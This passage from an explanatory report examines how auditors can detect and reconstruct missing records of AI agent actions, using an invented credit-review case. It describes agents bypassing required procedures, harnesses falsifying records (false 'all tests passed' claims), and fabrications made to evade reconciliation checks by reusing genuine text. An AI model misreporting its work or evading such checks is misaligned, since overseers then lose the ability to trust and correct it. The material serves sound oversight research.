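| None | Someone bypassed the review without recording it, or the log lost everything |

Suppose each completed review leaves two markers, and the log loses each marker independently with a probability of 0.5 percent. Both markers are then lost for 0.005², or 0.0025 percent, of completed reviews, which is about a quarter of one case among 9,900. If the 100 skipped reviews still leave no record, completed reviews make up only about 0.25 percent of the cases with no record, down from 33 percent in the earlier calculation.

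That improvement depends on the two losses being independent. If a crash destroys the buffer that holds both markers, or the reviewer reads the file in another program and gives the answer by phone, both records will be missing. If every loss were of this kind, the share would still be a third. The lender could reduce the risk by writing the entry marker to disk before the reviewer sees the file.

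The same principle applies to actions that software blocks. Aegis, the tool that checks an agent's calls before they run, records each call as allowed, blocked, pending or approved. *CXBench* (2026), a test of customer-service agents, keeps blocked attempts to submit a form as evidence that the agent tried to bypass the required procedure. It also distinguishes calls that the agent requested from submissions that the surrounding software started, which matters when an auditor has to decide whether the agent or the software exceeded its authority.

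Skip records are reliable only if every way of bypassing a step runs code that writes a skip record. An employee who changes an application's status directly in the database would bypass the review without creating a skip record.

### Agents that choose their own steps

The lender's credit process has a fixed order that someone could write down in advance. Many AI agents have no such order, because the language model chooses each step as it goes. Wu and colleagues note that the same task can lead to different tool orders, repeated calls or separate branches from one run to the next. *MANTRA* (2026), which generates compliance tests for agents, likewise starts from the problem that several different sequences of tool calls may all follow the rules.

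A process model is hard to set at the right level of strictness. A model that allows only one order will flag missing steps whenever an agent takes another valid route, while one that allows any step at any time will fit every log and detect nothing. The number of valid orders also grows quickly with the number of steps. An agent that can run six checks in any order has 6! = 720 ways to do so, and an auditor cannot tell from the process model where in that sequence a missing check belonged.

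Agents also depart from procedures they are supposed to follow. In Elkoussy and Perez's tests, each task had a known correct procedure, and all seven language models did worst on the overall order of tool calls, out of six aspects measured. Aligning such runs with the correct procedure would produce many model and log moves that reflect the agent's behaviour rather than lost records.

*Agentic AI Process Observability* (2025) separates variation that the agent's instructions require from variation caused by the unpredictability of the language model. If the lender tells its agent to query a second bureau for large loans, the records of small loans will lack that query by design. If the query is also missing from the records of some large loans, an auditor needs to investigate. The agent may have skipped the query, or the log may have lost it.

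Rules about a few required steps handle this freedom better than a full process model does. *MANTRA* accepts any run that contains the required calls, avoids forbidden ones and keeps dependent calls in the right order. The lender could let its agent gather information in any order and still require a reviewer's decision before a refusal. But these rules can't reveal a missing step that they don't cover, so if nobody wrote a rule about the fraud check, its absence will go unnoticed.

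Some rules concern data instead of steps. Elkoussy and Perez require every file path, identifier and number in an agent's final answer to appear in the output of some tool:

for every *e* in ent(*a*), *e* is in out(*τ*)

Here ent(*a*) is the set of such items in the answer *a*, and out(*τ*) is the set that the tools returned during the run *τ*. The rule is used to catch answers that a language model produced from memory. A lost tool record would also break the rule, so an auditor who finds a violation has to consider both explanations.

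### Learning the structure of agent runs

Several recent projects try to derive the structure of agent runs from logs so that people don't have to specify it by hand. *ATLAS* (2026) uses a language model to group an agent's actions into broader categories, then learns a Markov chain, a model that gives the probability of each next step from the current state. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) uses process mining to combine many runs into one workflow diagram. In its example, a main agent consults one of two checking agents and then makes the final access decision. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) turns the logs of two programming agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, into graphs and analyses how the agents move between phases such as locating a bug and testing a repair.

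These projects aim to explain or improve how agents work, not to find missing records. An auditor could still adapt them, for instance by flagging a run that goes straight from one step to another that almost never follows it. But a structure learned from logs has the same gaps as the logs. For example, a graph built from SWE-agent's saved records would lack the refused replies that those records omit.

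*AGENTTRAILS*, the system by Wu and colleagues, rebuilds the dependencies between tool calls from an ordinary chronological log. For each output *e*ⱼ of call *j*, it collects the strings that identify that output, *K*(*e*ⱼ), such as a filename or web address. It then adds a link from the output to a later call *i* if the arguments of that call mention one of these strings:

*K*(*e*ⱼ) ∩ refs(*c*ᵢ) ≠ ∅, with *j* < *i*

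If the bureau's reply contained the reference CB-310 and the scoring call included CB-310 among its arguments, *AGENTTRAILS* would link the two. It also collects weaker clues, such as shared search terms, and lets a language model propose corrections to the graph. The software keeps exact matches separate from these suggestions, which matters in an audit because a suggested link is weaker evidence that one step used another's output.

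Such a graph could reveal missing records in two ways, although Wu and colleagues do not test either. If a call mentions CB-310 and no earlier record contains it, the record of the step that produced it may be missing. The system can also merge several runs into one graph and count how many of them contain each step. If 49 of 50 referred applications include a review and one does not, the exception is worth checking. The system already uses such counts to find rare branches and redundant calls.

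The evidence for *AGENTTRAILS* is still thin. In one physics task, Wu and colleagues compared the graph with the list of tools the task was expected to need, and found every required step. They call the early accuracy results on their hand-annotated runs promising but give no error rate. A full evaluation is under way. They have no standard collection of correct graphs to test against, and have not decided how to weigh the features used to match steps across runs or assessed the system on very long runs or large collections.

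A useful test for auditors would delete known records from complete agent runs, as Rogge-Solti and colleagues did with surgical cases, and count how many deletions the graph revealed. It should also include steps that were skipped, to measure how often the method confuses skipped steps with deleted records. A method based on data links is likely to have difficulty with approvals. If the lender's reviewer only clicks "refuse", the decision may produce no filename or reference that would appear in the next call, and the graph without R6 would look complete.

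## What does an independent second record reveal?

An independent record covers the same events as the lender's log but is written by a party or component that the lender's AI system does not control. It can help an auditor find out whether the reviewer skipped A-2041 or the log lost its record of the review.

In the earlier example of 10,000 referred applications, about 150 had no review record. Suppose reviewers must confirm each decision through an authorization server, a system that issues permissions and keeps its own log. If the server's log has a decision for 50 of the 150, the lender's log lost those 50 records, or about 0.5 percent of the 9,900 completed reviews. The other 100 applications have no decision in either log, so if the server's log is complete, nobody reviewed them.

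The comparison should also run the other way. If the lender's log includes a review that the server lacks, either the server lost a record or the review never took place. Comparing two records in both directions is called reconciliation. Financial auditors do something similar when they trace third-party confirmations into a company's books to test whether the books are complete.

### A proof about omitted actions

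*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves that in some systems an auditor cannot confirm compliance without better independent records. The proof concerns claims about every action of some kind, such as "a person reviewed every referred application before the lender refused it". An auditor applies a fixed rule to the records, and the rule returns "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". The rule is sound if it returns "supported" only for true claims and "contradicted" only for false ones.

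The model makes three main assumptions:

- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records. It may leave out an action, but it never records an action it did not take.
- An independent writer accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party cannot alter or forge those records.
- If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the holder of that account gave it.

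A "world" is one possible history of the period, including the records it left, that fits these assumptions. In one world, the lender refuses 40 referred applications, each after a review. In a second world, it refuses the same 40 after review and a 41st without one, and the harness leaves the 41st out of the log. The two logs are identical, so a rule that reads only the log must return the same result in both worlds. "Supported" would be wrong in the second world and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so a sound rule has to return "undecidable".

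The same-records lemma applies whenever a rule takes the same records as input in two worlds and the claim holds in only one of them.

The coverage corollary extends the lemma. Suppose that any world could gain a violating action without a change to the independent records that a rule reads. Then no sound rule ever returns "supported". The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose a sound rule returns "supported" in some world.
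2. The claim must be true in that world, or the rule would already be wrong.
3. Add a violating action that the audited party leaves out of its own log. By assumption, the independent records stay the same.
4. The rule reads the same records as before and returns "supported" again, but the claim is now false. The rule is therefore not sound, which contradicts step 1.

Under the same condition, signatures, hash chains and independently held checkpoints cannot justify "supported" either. Software computes them from the entries that the audited party submits, which do not include an omitted action. They are therefore the same whether or not the action happened, and they still verify.

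It also follows that if a policy requires a person to approve the details of each action, and the independent records do not show such an approval for some action, no sound rule can return "supported". The audited party is assumed not to invent entries about its own actions, but this assumption does not cover approvals by other people. The harness could therefore write "reviewer approved" beside A-2041 even if nobody had approved that action.

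Proving a violation takes less evidence. One refusal, plus a complete approval log with no approval for it, contradicts the claim even if other records are missing. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* illustrates this with an invented case of a single unapproved email.

### Which assumptions carry the proof?

The coverage and integrity results depend mainly on the condition that a violation can leave every independent record unchanged, which is true of some systems but not others. If every refusal letter must pass through a mail gateway run by another team, the 41st refusal adds an entry to the gateway's log, and the proof no longer applies. The lender still would not have proved compliance, because the corollaries give only necessary conditions. It would also need evidence that no refusal can bypass the gateway, and an approval for every refusal.

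The strict definition of soundness also matters because it allows no chance of a wrong verdict. Auditors usually work with samples and tolerate small errors, but *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* covers neither practice. An auditor whose tests showed that the lender's harness rarely lost records could reasonably conclude that unrecorded refusals were unlikely. But that conclusion would rest on the tests, because the log would look the same whether or not there had been unrecorded refusals.

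The assumption that the audited party never invents an action may not hold for a dishonest operator, but the coverage and integrity results do not depend on it. If the operator can also invent actions, even more histories could have produced the same log. The contradiction result does depend on the assumption, because a violation that appears only in the audited party's log must have really happened for the result to hold.

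### The Hearsay experiment

Dai and colleagues tested how well a second record works on real software, which the proof does not show. They did this in Hearsay, the experiment that exposed the tool calls missing from SWE-agent's records. Eight of the fourteen programming tasks recreated failures from production systems with synthetic data, such as a trial-run option that changes files when it should not. The other six came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real bugs in open-source Python projects.

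Three of the five harnesses (Aider, Cline and opencode) are products for programmers, and the other two (SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent) are research tools. Each harness attempted each task twice with a given model.

| Set of runs | Model | Harnesses | Runs | Altered copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | Claude Sonnet 5 | All five | 140 | 115 |
| Held-out | DeepSeek V4 Pro | All five | 140 | 115 |
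| Rules fixed in advance | GPT-5.5 | Aider, SWE-agent, mini-SWE-agent | 84 | 66 |
| False records written during the run | Claude Sonnet 5 | Aider | 28 | None |
| False results given to the model | Claude Sonnet 5 | mini-SWE-agent | 14 | None |

A script made each altered copy by changing one item in a run's saved record. An omission removed an item, a rewrite changed it (for example, from a failed test to a passed one), and a fabrication added an entry for something that never happened.

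The researchers wanted the alterations to leave no obvious traces. They showed Claude Sonnet 5 each original beside its altered copy, asked which was which, and repaired the script until the model did little better than chance. Its accuracy fell from 84 to 57.5 percent over five rounds. A DeepSeek model still picked the altered copy 61 percent of the time, so some traces probably remained.

The independent record, which the researchers call a ledger, came from software outside the harness. A proxy between the harness and the model logged every request and reply, and other software logged each program that started and each file that changed. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the harness had no permission to write the outside software's entries, and its only network route led through the proxy. No attempt to connect by another route succeeded in any of the 84 runs.

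### What readers noticed

Three language models and a panel of twenty people read the 115 originals and 115 altered copies from the primary runs. No reader saw an original beside its copy. Three panel members judged each record, and the majority decided. The table shows how often each model and the panel judged a record to be altered.

| Reader | Originals | All altered copies | Omissions | Rewrites | Fabrications |
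|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5% | 49% | 39% | 39% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 42% | 85% | 83% | 79% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20% | 49% | 22% | 46% | 80% |
| People | 10% | 37% | 35% | 25% | 46% |

Gemini flagged the most altered copies, but it also flagged two in five originals. Claude was about nine times as likely to flag an altered copy as an original, while Gemini was only twice as likely, so a flag from Claude is much stronger evidence of alteration. DeepSeek flagged 22 percent of the records with an omission and 20 percent of the originals, so its flags are nearly useless for finding missing items.

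The models could usually identify the software fault from the records. Claude named it in 91 percent of runs, Gemini in 74 percent and DeepSeek in 81 percent. From the final code alone, none named it in more than 17 percent. They were much worse at judging their evidence. DeepSeek reported that 94 percent of the passages it cited rested on something other than the agent's own words, but a mechanical check showed that only 48 percent did. For Gemini the figures were 96 and 41 percent, and for Claude they were 87 and 69 percent.

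In another test, the researchers modified Aider to write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a paragraph claiming that every test had passed. The researchers also added a hash chain to Aider's own record. The chain verified in all 28 runs, but comparing the record with the ledger exposed the falsification in each one.

Claude and DeepSeek were then asked directly whether each of these records was faithful. Claude flagged all 14 records with the added paragraph, but only 7 of the 14 with a missing reply, compared with 5 of 13 faithful records. DeepSeek flagged 8 of the 14 with a missing reply, compared with 11 of 14 faithful ones. A careful reader had reason to doubt the added paragraph because it described a test run for which the record contained no output, while a missing reply left no claim to doubt.

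### The query and the reverse check

Access to the ledger did not make the models noticeably better at naming the fault, and the researchers did not ask them to use it to look for alterations. They compared the two accounts with software instead. The software splits the ledger and the harness's record into items, each of which is a piece of model text, the arguments of a tool call or a tool's output. Let *L* be the items in the ledger, *R* the items in the record and *X* the items exempt from the comparison. In simplified form, the two checks are

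query: *L* \ *R*  
reverse check: (*R* \ *L*) \ *X*

The symbol \ means "without". The query lists items in the ledger that the record lacks, which are omissions. The reverse check lists items in the record that the ledger lacks, which are fabrications or rewrites.

Exemptions are necessary because some genuine entries have no counterpart in the ledger. For example, a run's final tool output often never goes back to the model, so it does not pass through the proxy. Without an exemption, the reverse check would flag that output in almost every run of some harnesses.

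Dai and colleagues defined seven kinds of exemption by an item's place in the record or its relation to other items, not by its wording. An early draft exempted text that contained Aider's standard error messages, but they replaced that rule because a harness could put the same words into a fabricated entry.

### How well reconciliation worked

| Test | Omissions found | Rewrites found | Fabrications found | All alterations found | Unaltered records flagged by the reverse check |
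|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out runs | 43 of 44 | 28 of 28 | 38 of 43 | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| GPT-5.5, three harnesses | 29 of 30 | 16 of 17 | 19 of 19 | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5, Cline and opencode | 21 of 21 | 10 of 12 | 21 of 23 | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The GPT-5.5 result for three harnesses is the strongest evidence, because the researchers fixed every rule and exemption before any of those records existed. The software also read one record at a time, as an auditor would, and could not compare an altered copy with its original. It raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. If those records were independent, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.5 percent. They came from repeated runs of the same fourteen tasks, so the uncertainty is somewhat greater.

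The query reported missing items in 15 of those 84 records. All 15 reports were correct, because SWE-agent had dropped the tool calls.

The held-out test produced a single false alarm only after the researchers had read some of the unaltered records and added exemptions. With only the exemptions they had named beforehand, the reverse check flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records. Most of these alarms came from final tool outputs, which the researchers had already exempted for one harness but not for the others. An auditor who meets a new log format should therefore expect to investigate many harmless mismatches at first.

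The researchers later added Cline and opencode to the GPT-5.5 test under the same rules. Their planned script could not properly read opencode's database export and found only three of opencode's eight omissions. After they decoded the export, the script found all eight. Without that correction, the total would be 47 of 56.

A check that is too lax to detect anything will also raise no false alarms. To test for this, the researchers compared each of 199 unaltered records with the ledger from a different task, and the reverse check flagged all 199.

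### Alterations that the checks missed

Two of the 66 alterations went undetected. In one, a test result in a run's final tool output was changed from "FAILED" to "PASSED". That output never went back to the model, and the reverse check exempted it. In the other, the researchers' script removed an item from a mini-SWE-agent record.

Copied text is a more serious weakness. Dai and colleagues gave a language model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add one fabrication to each of 100 records. The checks caught all 65 fabrications that contained new text. They missed all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the same run, because the reverse check tested only whether the ledger contained the text. A stricter version, which generally lets each ledger item account for only one item in the record, caught all 50 attempts in the second round after a one-line repair. It also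 wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered Cline records.

The lender could have the same weakness. If its reviewers' decisions all read "approved", a dishonest operator could copy one approval to cover several applications. The second record therefore needs to tie each approval to an application number.

A harness can also give the model the same false information that it puts in the record. In 14 runs, the researchers modified mini-SWE-agent to report a failed test as passed, both to the model and in the record. The false result also entered the ledger's log of model traffic, but the ledger separately held each program's exit code, a number that indicates whether the program succeeded. A test failed in 11 of the runs, and the exit codes exposed the false report in all 11, with no false alarms in 14 comparison runs.

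The exit code shows only that a program failed, not what it output. The reverse check also ignores the prompts a harness writes, because no other party can confirm their content. If the lender's harness sent the model the words "the reviewer has refused A-2041", the ledger would show that the harness sent them, but not that a reviewer had decided anything.

These detection rates come from short coding tasks with one operator and may not carry over to credit decisions, which involve more companies and human steps.

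### Where to place the second writer

A second record covers only events that pass through the place where someone records them. For A-2041, that place determines whether the second record can help with the missing review.

| Writer | What its record could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Credit bureau | The query and the reply | Everything the lender did with the reply |
| Model provider | Prompts and responses | Calls to other models, and the reviewer's own work |
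| Observer in the operating system | Programs, file changes and network traffic on one computer | A review on another computer |
| Authorization server | The reviewer's approval, account and time | A decision that the reviewer gave by phone |
| Mail gateway | The refusal letter | A refusal by phone or on the website |

Only the authorization server's record could directly replace R6. The mail gateway's records would also help, because an auditor could start from the letters sent and look for an approval for each one. Even if the bureau's log were complete, an auditor might still be unable to reach a conclusion about the review.

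*AgentSight* (2025), for example, observes an agent from within the operating system. It uses eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the system's core, to record the agent's encrypted network traffic and system actions. It can therefore compare what the agent requested with what the computer did.

Vispute and Kadam propose three simpler observers to check the structured records that their agents fill in. A wrapper logs each tool request and its result, a command-line setting logs each command before it runs, and a background program logs file changes. A script then compares these logs with the agent's account and calculates a fidelity score between 0 and 1. In their example, an agent reported a search in the Montreal region, but its tool call specified Ashburn. The agent's record included the search, so counting steps would not have revealed the error.

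*HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating systems of several agents, places observers at five points: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, writes to memory and delegations. Each channel has its own sequence numbers, so a record omitted later leaves a gap in the numbering. This works only for channels that an observer covers, so if an agent finds another way to send a message, the numbering will show no gap.

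An observer is harder to bypass when it controls something the agent needs. In *Agent Authenticator* (2026), every call that requires a credential goes through a separate component, which records the call as it signs or refuses it. Each signed call also carries the latest fingerprint of the component's log, which gives the receiving service a checkpoint. Records of actions that need no credential, such as edits to local files, still depend on the harness's own report, and the log labels them as such. An administrator can switch the component off, but its signed heartbeats would then stop.

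### Receipts from the other party

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, moves the second writer outside the operator's systems altogether. Under his protocol, Sello, the service that receives an agent's call writes a receipt:

1. The agent presents an authorization token that contains its owner's public encryption key.
2. The service carries out or refuses the call and notes the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the input and output.
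3. It encrypts these details with the owner's key and signs the receipt with its own.
4. It publishes the receipt in a public log that only accepts additions.
5. The owner finds the receipts for that token, checks the signatures and decrypts the details.

The agent and its operator do not have the service's signing key, so they cannot forge a receipt. If the credit bureau used Sello, the lender could lose R2 and R3 and still prove that the query took place.

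Sello would not help with R6, because the reviewer works for the lender and no outside service takes part in the review. Figuera acknowledges other limits. An agent that avoids participating services leaves no receipts, a service can collude with the operator, and services currently have no reason to issue receipts.

The protocol also assumes that the owner wants to check on the operator. A lender that runs its own agent is both owner and operator, so an applicant or regulator would need the lender's cooperation to read the encrypted details. But the part of the receipt that identifies the token and the signing key stays readable. An auditor who knew the token could count the bureau's receipts and compare the total with the lender's log.

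### When one company runs both records

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* treats a mail gateway and an authorization server as independent when other teams in the same company run them. That is reasonable if the concern is a faulty agent or a team that wants to hide its own mistake, but it is not enough if a senior manager can order every team to delete its records. Similarly, *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a log that only accepts additions may expose tampering, but if the operator controls it, an outsider still has to trust the operator.

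The Hearsay ledger has this limitation because its operator could rewrite it. To check for rewriting, Dai and colleagues compared the ledger with the model provider's stored copies of the GPT-5.5 calls. Every copy the provider returned matched the ledger exactly, but calls without a returned copy had no outside confirmation. A provider may also have its own interests. OpenAI, for example, makes both the Codex harness and the models behind it, so its copy would not be independent in a dispute over whether Codex had malfunctioned.

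Two records can fail together even when the systems that write them accurately log what they receive. If the authorization server and the harness store their logs on the same disk, one fault can destroy both. Two records can also contain the same false input, as when the falsified test result reached both the record and the log of model traffic. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that anyone who labels a result "verified" name the checker, the evidence it used and how it is separate from the system it checked. Where full independence is impossible, the label should also disclose the assumptions that the checker and the system share.

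### The cost in privacy and storage

A second record creates another copy of sensitive data. In the credit case, a log of all model traffic could include the applicant's income, debts and credit history, and possibly the reviewer's reasoning. A breach of either system would expose this data.

Storing hashes instead of content reduces this risk but makes the second record less useful when the original is missing. Suppose the authorization server kept only a hash of the reviewer's decision. If R6 survived, the auditor could hash it and check for a match. If R6 were lost, the hash would show that the reviewer had submitted something, but not why they refused the loan. A bare hash of a one-word decision also protects it poorly, because anyone could hash "approve" and "refuse" and see which one matches.

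*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* recommends that the second writer keep only the fields an auditor needs to test the claim, with limits on access and retention. To test whether a review preceded each refusal, the lender's authorization server would need to record the application number, the reviewer's account, the decision and the time, but not the applicant's bank statements. *When Agents Act Unwatched* adds that different readers need different views. An auditor may need the permissions and software versions behind an action, while the applicant should see only the action that affected her, its stated basis, who was responsible and how to challenge it.

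Storage and speed are smaller obstacles. In the main GPT-5.5 test, the Hearsay ledger needed at least 1.08 times as much space as the records it checked, mostly to store a copy of them. In practice it took 2.78 times as much, because SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent rewrite their whole file at every step and the ledger kept each version. The proxy added a median of about 1.2 milliseconds per model call, or 0.5 milliseconds in the setup with restricted network access.

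## Can a missing step be reconstructed?

If no second record holds the reviewer's decision on A-2041, an auditor can try to reconstruct it by inferring it from the records around it, looking for marks that the software placed in its output beforehand, or running the system again. Nian and colleagues point out that no later analysis can recover a field if every record omits it and the surviving content holds no trace of it.

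### Inference from the surrounding records

A later record can prove that an earlier event occurred but may reveal little about what the event contained. The bureau's reply proves that the query was sent, but without R2, an auditor would know only the details of the query that the bureau repeated in its reply.

The refusal does not prove that there was a review, but suppose a witness confirmed that one took place. The surrounding records would then narrow down some of the details:

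| Detail of the review | What the other records suggest | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Between the referral (R5) and the refusal (R7) | How long the reviewer spent on the file |
| Reviewer | Someone on duty that day | Which person, unless only one was working |
| Decision | Probably to refuse | Whether the agent carried out the decision correctly |
| Reasons | The score and the bureau's reply were available | What the reviewer read and what persuaded them |

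Inferring the reviewer's decision from the agent's refusal assumes that the agent followed that decision. If the reviewer approved the loan and the agent refused it by mistake, the same seven records would survive, and the reconstruction would hide the error.

*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) offers a more careful way to reason from later actions. To judge whether an agent treated a requirement *r* as settled after step *t*, its method looks at the agent's next relevant action, *a*ₜ₊₁:

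*β*ₜ(*r*) = *f*(*a*ₜ₊₁, *r*)

Here *f* is the rule that interprets the action. The method keeps the finding from this rule separate from evidence that comes from outside the agent, such as a tool's output, and reports any conflict between them. In A-2041, the lender's agent issued the refusal as if the review was settled, but no outside evidence confirms that there was a review.

It is also hard to infer what an agent concluded from a result. In Vispute and Kadam's database example, a tool reports that two machines are working and a third is not accepting connections. The saved state contains that reply, but it may not show that the agent concluded the third machine was causing the customers' complaints, or that it then dropped its original plan.

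### Marks in the text

Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, present Implicit Execution Tracing (IET), a method for finding out which agents wrote which parts of a text when the logs and names are gone. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software uses these scores to pick one at random. IET changes the scores slightly, using a secret key for each agent:

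1. The software shuffles the vocabulary in an order that depends on the agent's key and the preceding text.
2. It adjusts the scores by small amounts in a pattern set by the key, then reverses the shuffle.
3. It picks the next token using the adjusted scores.
4. Later, an auditor with a register of all the keys measures how well the text fits each agent's pattern.

The auditor averages the fit over a window of *w* tokens:

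*f*(*t*, *a*) = (1/*w*) Σ *x*ⱼ(*a*), for *j* from *t* to *t* + *w* − 1

Here *x*ⱼ(*a*) is the fit between token *j* and the pattern of agent *a*. A single token is weak evidence of who wrote it, but over the 64 tokens used in the main tests, the true author's average fit tends to stand out. The software marks a hand-off wherever the leading agent changes.

The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, in groups of four, five or six agents arranged in a chain, a star (around a central agent) or a tree. Each of the nine combinations of group size and arrangement had 484 samples.

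| Method | Tokens assigned to the right agent |
|---|---|
| IET | 81.8–86.7% |
| Two older marking methods, adapted to several agents | 74.4–84.2% |
| Statistical model that compares the text with a profile of each agent | 72.9–76.6% |
| Language models asked to work out the authors | 19.2–32.1% |

IET also recovered the order of the hand-offs well, scoring 0.912 to 0.949 out of 1 for similarity to the true order. But this is the order in which passages appear in the finished text. It does not show which agents exchanged messages, and agents that worked at the same time still appear one after another.

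The marks survived some damage to the text. In a chain of four agents, accuracy fell by 0.6 percent when the researchers kept only 75 percent of the text, by 5.3 percent when they translated it into Chinese and back, and by 5.6 percent when they replaced a tenth of the passages with unmarked text. In these tests, the researchers gave the software the start and end of each passage, so the results do not show how well it finds hand-offs in damaged text. Cutting text also removes its marks, so if everything an agent wrote were cut, the remaining text would contain no sign that the agent had taken part.

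### The missing-log experiments in *Auditable Agents*

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues use the IET results to argue that some accountability can survive the loss of logs. They also report a test on Who&When, a collection of failed tasks labeled with the agent responsible and the step where the decisive error occurred. They removed the agents' names from the transcripts or scrambled the boundaries between messages, then asked a language model which agent was responsible. The ranges below cover three ways of asking the question.

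| Transcript | Right agent named, without IET | Right agent named, with IET |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 35.2–54.3% | 33.1–54.2% |
| Names removed | 0–4.2% | 21.5–24.5% |
| Boundaries scrambled | 24.5–33.5% | 35.3–37.0% |

IET helped, but when the names were missing, the model still failed to name the right agent in more than three-quarters of cases and found the decisive step in at most 14.7 percent. Part of the problem was the model that judged the transcripts, again Llama-3.1-8B, which was right at most about half the time even when nothing was missing. In a third test, on the transcripts from the main experiment, replacing personal details with placeholders had little effect on IET's accuracy in most settings.

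These experiments identified which agents wrote the surviving text. The researchers did not try to restore a deleted tool call or approval. Nian and colleagues therefore claim direct support only for assigning responsibility and partial support for recovering actions. They state that this kind of recovery cannot be used to check whether an agent followed a policy or to repair an altered record. They also acknowledge that the evidence comes from their own tool and that they have not tested it against an attacker who tries to remove the marks. IET assumes that every agent cooperates.

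In the credit case, IET could show that the lender's agent wrote the refusal letter. If the lender required reviewers to write the reasons themselves, the agent's mark in the paragraph giving the reasons would be evidence of a breach, though the reviewer might still have read and accepted the text. A missing mark would be only weak evidence that a person wrote the paragraph, because heavy rewriting also removes marks. If the reviewer only clicked "refuse", there would be no text to examine.

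### Marks in an agent's choices

*AgentMark* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) hides an identifier in an agent's choices, such as which tool to use next. The agent first lists its options and gives each a probability. The software then picks one using a secret key, the context and the bits of the identifier, without changing any option's overall probability.

Suppose the lender's agent can query either of two credit bureaus and gives bureau A a probability of 70 percent and bureau B 30 percent. AgentMark divides the choice into two cases:

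| Chance of this case | Available options | Information hidden in the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | A only | None |
| 60% | A or B, equally likely | 1 bit |

The total probability of A is still 0.4 + (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.7. The key determines which case applies, so an auditor with the key can read the hidden bit from the agent's choice. When an agent is almost certain what to do next, its choice can carry very little information.

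To protect the identifier against missing steps, AgentMark makes each hidden bit a combination of several of the identifier's bits. The auditor then has a set of equations to solve and does not need any particular step to survive. With an identifier of *L* bits and *r* surviving hidden bits, where *r* ≥ *L*, the chance of recovering the identifier is at least

1 − 2^−(*r* − *L*)

For an 8-bit identifier in a run that carries 24 hidden bits, spread evenly over its steps, this gives:

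| Steps lost | Hidden bits left | Chance of recovering the identifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | At least 99.99% |
| 25% | 18 | At least 99.9% |
| 50% | 12 | At least 93.75% |
| 75% | 6 | None, because there are too few equations |

These values are calculated, not measured. In tests on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, AgentMark hid an average of 25.5 bits per task on one set of tasks and 28.4 on another. On ToolBench, which tests the use of software tools and is closer to the lender's work, the average was only 4.93 bits. That is too few for an 8-bit identifier, so an auditor would usually need to combine several runs.

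Huang and colleagues tested recovery by deleting ToolBench steps at random, at rates from 0 to 100 percent, and repeating each deletion 30 times per run. AgentMark's coding withstood much heavier losses than simply repeating the identifier, and combining runs helped further. But the researchers used 25 runs long enough to give the full identifier when nothing was missing, so the results do not represent a typical ToolBench run.

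The auditor also needs the agent's list of probabilities and the context for every surviving step. When the researchers reworded the agent's observations without changing the facts, only 16.84 percent of the marked steps still gave the same hidden bits.

AgentMark recovers the identifier but not the erased steps. If half the records of A-2041 disappeared, AgentMark might still show that the lender's agent made the surviving choices, but it could not show what the agent chose in the missing steps. It would also reveal nothing about the reviewer, whose decision did not pass through the software that adds the marks.

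### Running the system again

A rerun can sometimes restore a lost result exactly. If the policy check in event 5 is an ordinary rule in code and the lender kept the code and its inputs, an auditor can run it again and get the same answer. A rerun is much less reliable for a language model, which usually selects its output at random from a range of possibilities.

Suppose the missing step was a model's recommendation, and the model recommends refusal 80 percent of the time on this input and approval 20 percent of the time. Many reruns would reveal those percentages but not which recommendation the model made in the original run. Even under identical conditions, the chance that a single rerun matches the original is

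0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

An auditor without the original could not tell whether the rerun was one of the 68 percent that match.

A rerun rarely takes place under the original conditions. The bureau may have updated the applicant's file, or the provider may have changed the model. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) notes that models can still vary in practice even with random sampling turned off. Zhou tested nine models from seven providers and found a 5.8-fold variation in how consistently they reproduced their outputs.

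Small differences also add up over a run. Huang and colleagues repeated the same tasks and compared the probabilities the agent gave its options, using a measure that is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. At the first step, the difference was about 0.07 on ToolBench and 0.08 on ALFWorld. Over whole runs, it averaged 0.18 on ToolBench and 0.46 on ALFWorld, because the agent's earlier choices had led to different situations. A rerun is therefore less reliable for reconstructing a late step than an early one.

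Zhou uses reruns for a narrower purpose, which is to test whether an agent really used the model it declared. If an agent passes *n* checks, the rate *ε* at which a substitute model could be giving different results is limited to

*ε* ≤ 1 − *α*^(1/*n*)

where *α* is the accepted chance of error. If *α* is 5 percent, one successful check allows *ε* to be as high as 95 percent, while 100 checks reduce the limit to about 3 percent. Each check compares a rerun with a recorded output, so it cannot be used on a step whose output is missing.

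A rerun can also have side effects, such as a second search on the applicant's credit file. Vispute and Kadam propose a "mock replay", which gives the agent the recorded tool results instead of contacting live systems. Its main purpose is to show how another model or set of instructions would have handled the same case. This is useful for testing, but it is not a record of the original decision.

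The review itself has no software to rerun. The lender could ask someone to review A-2041 again. A second refusal would suggest that the first was reasonable, but it would not show that anyone had reviewed the application before the letter went out.

### Explanations after the event

Asking the lender's agent about the review adds no evidence about the missing step if the history given to the agent lacks R6. A language model has no record of an earlier run unless software supplies it, so without R6 the model's answer can only combine the surviving records with a guess.

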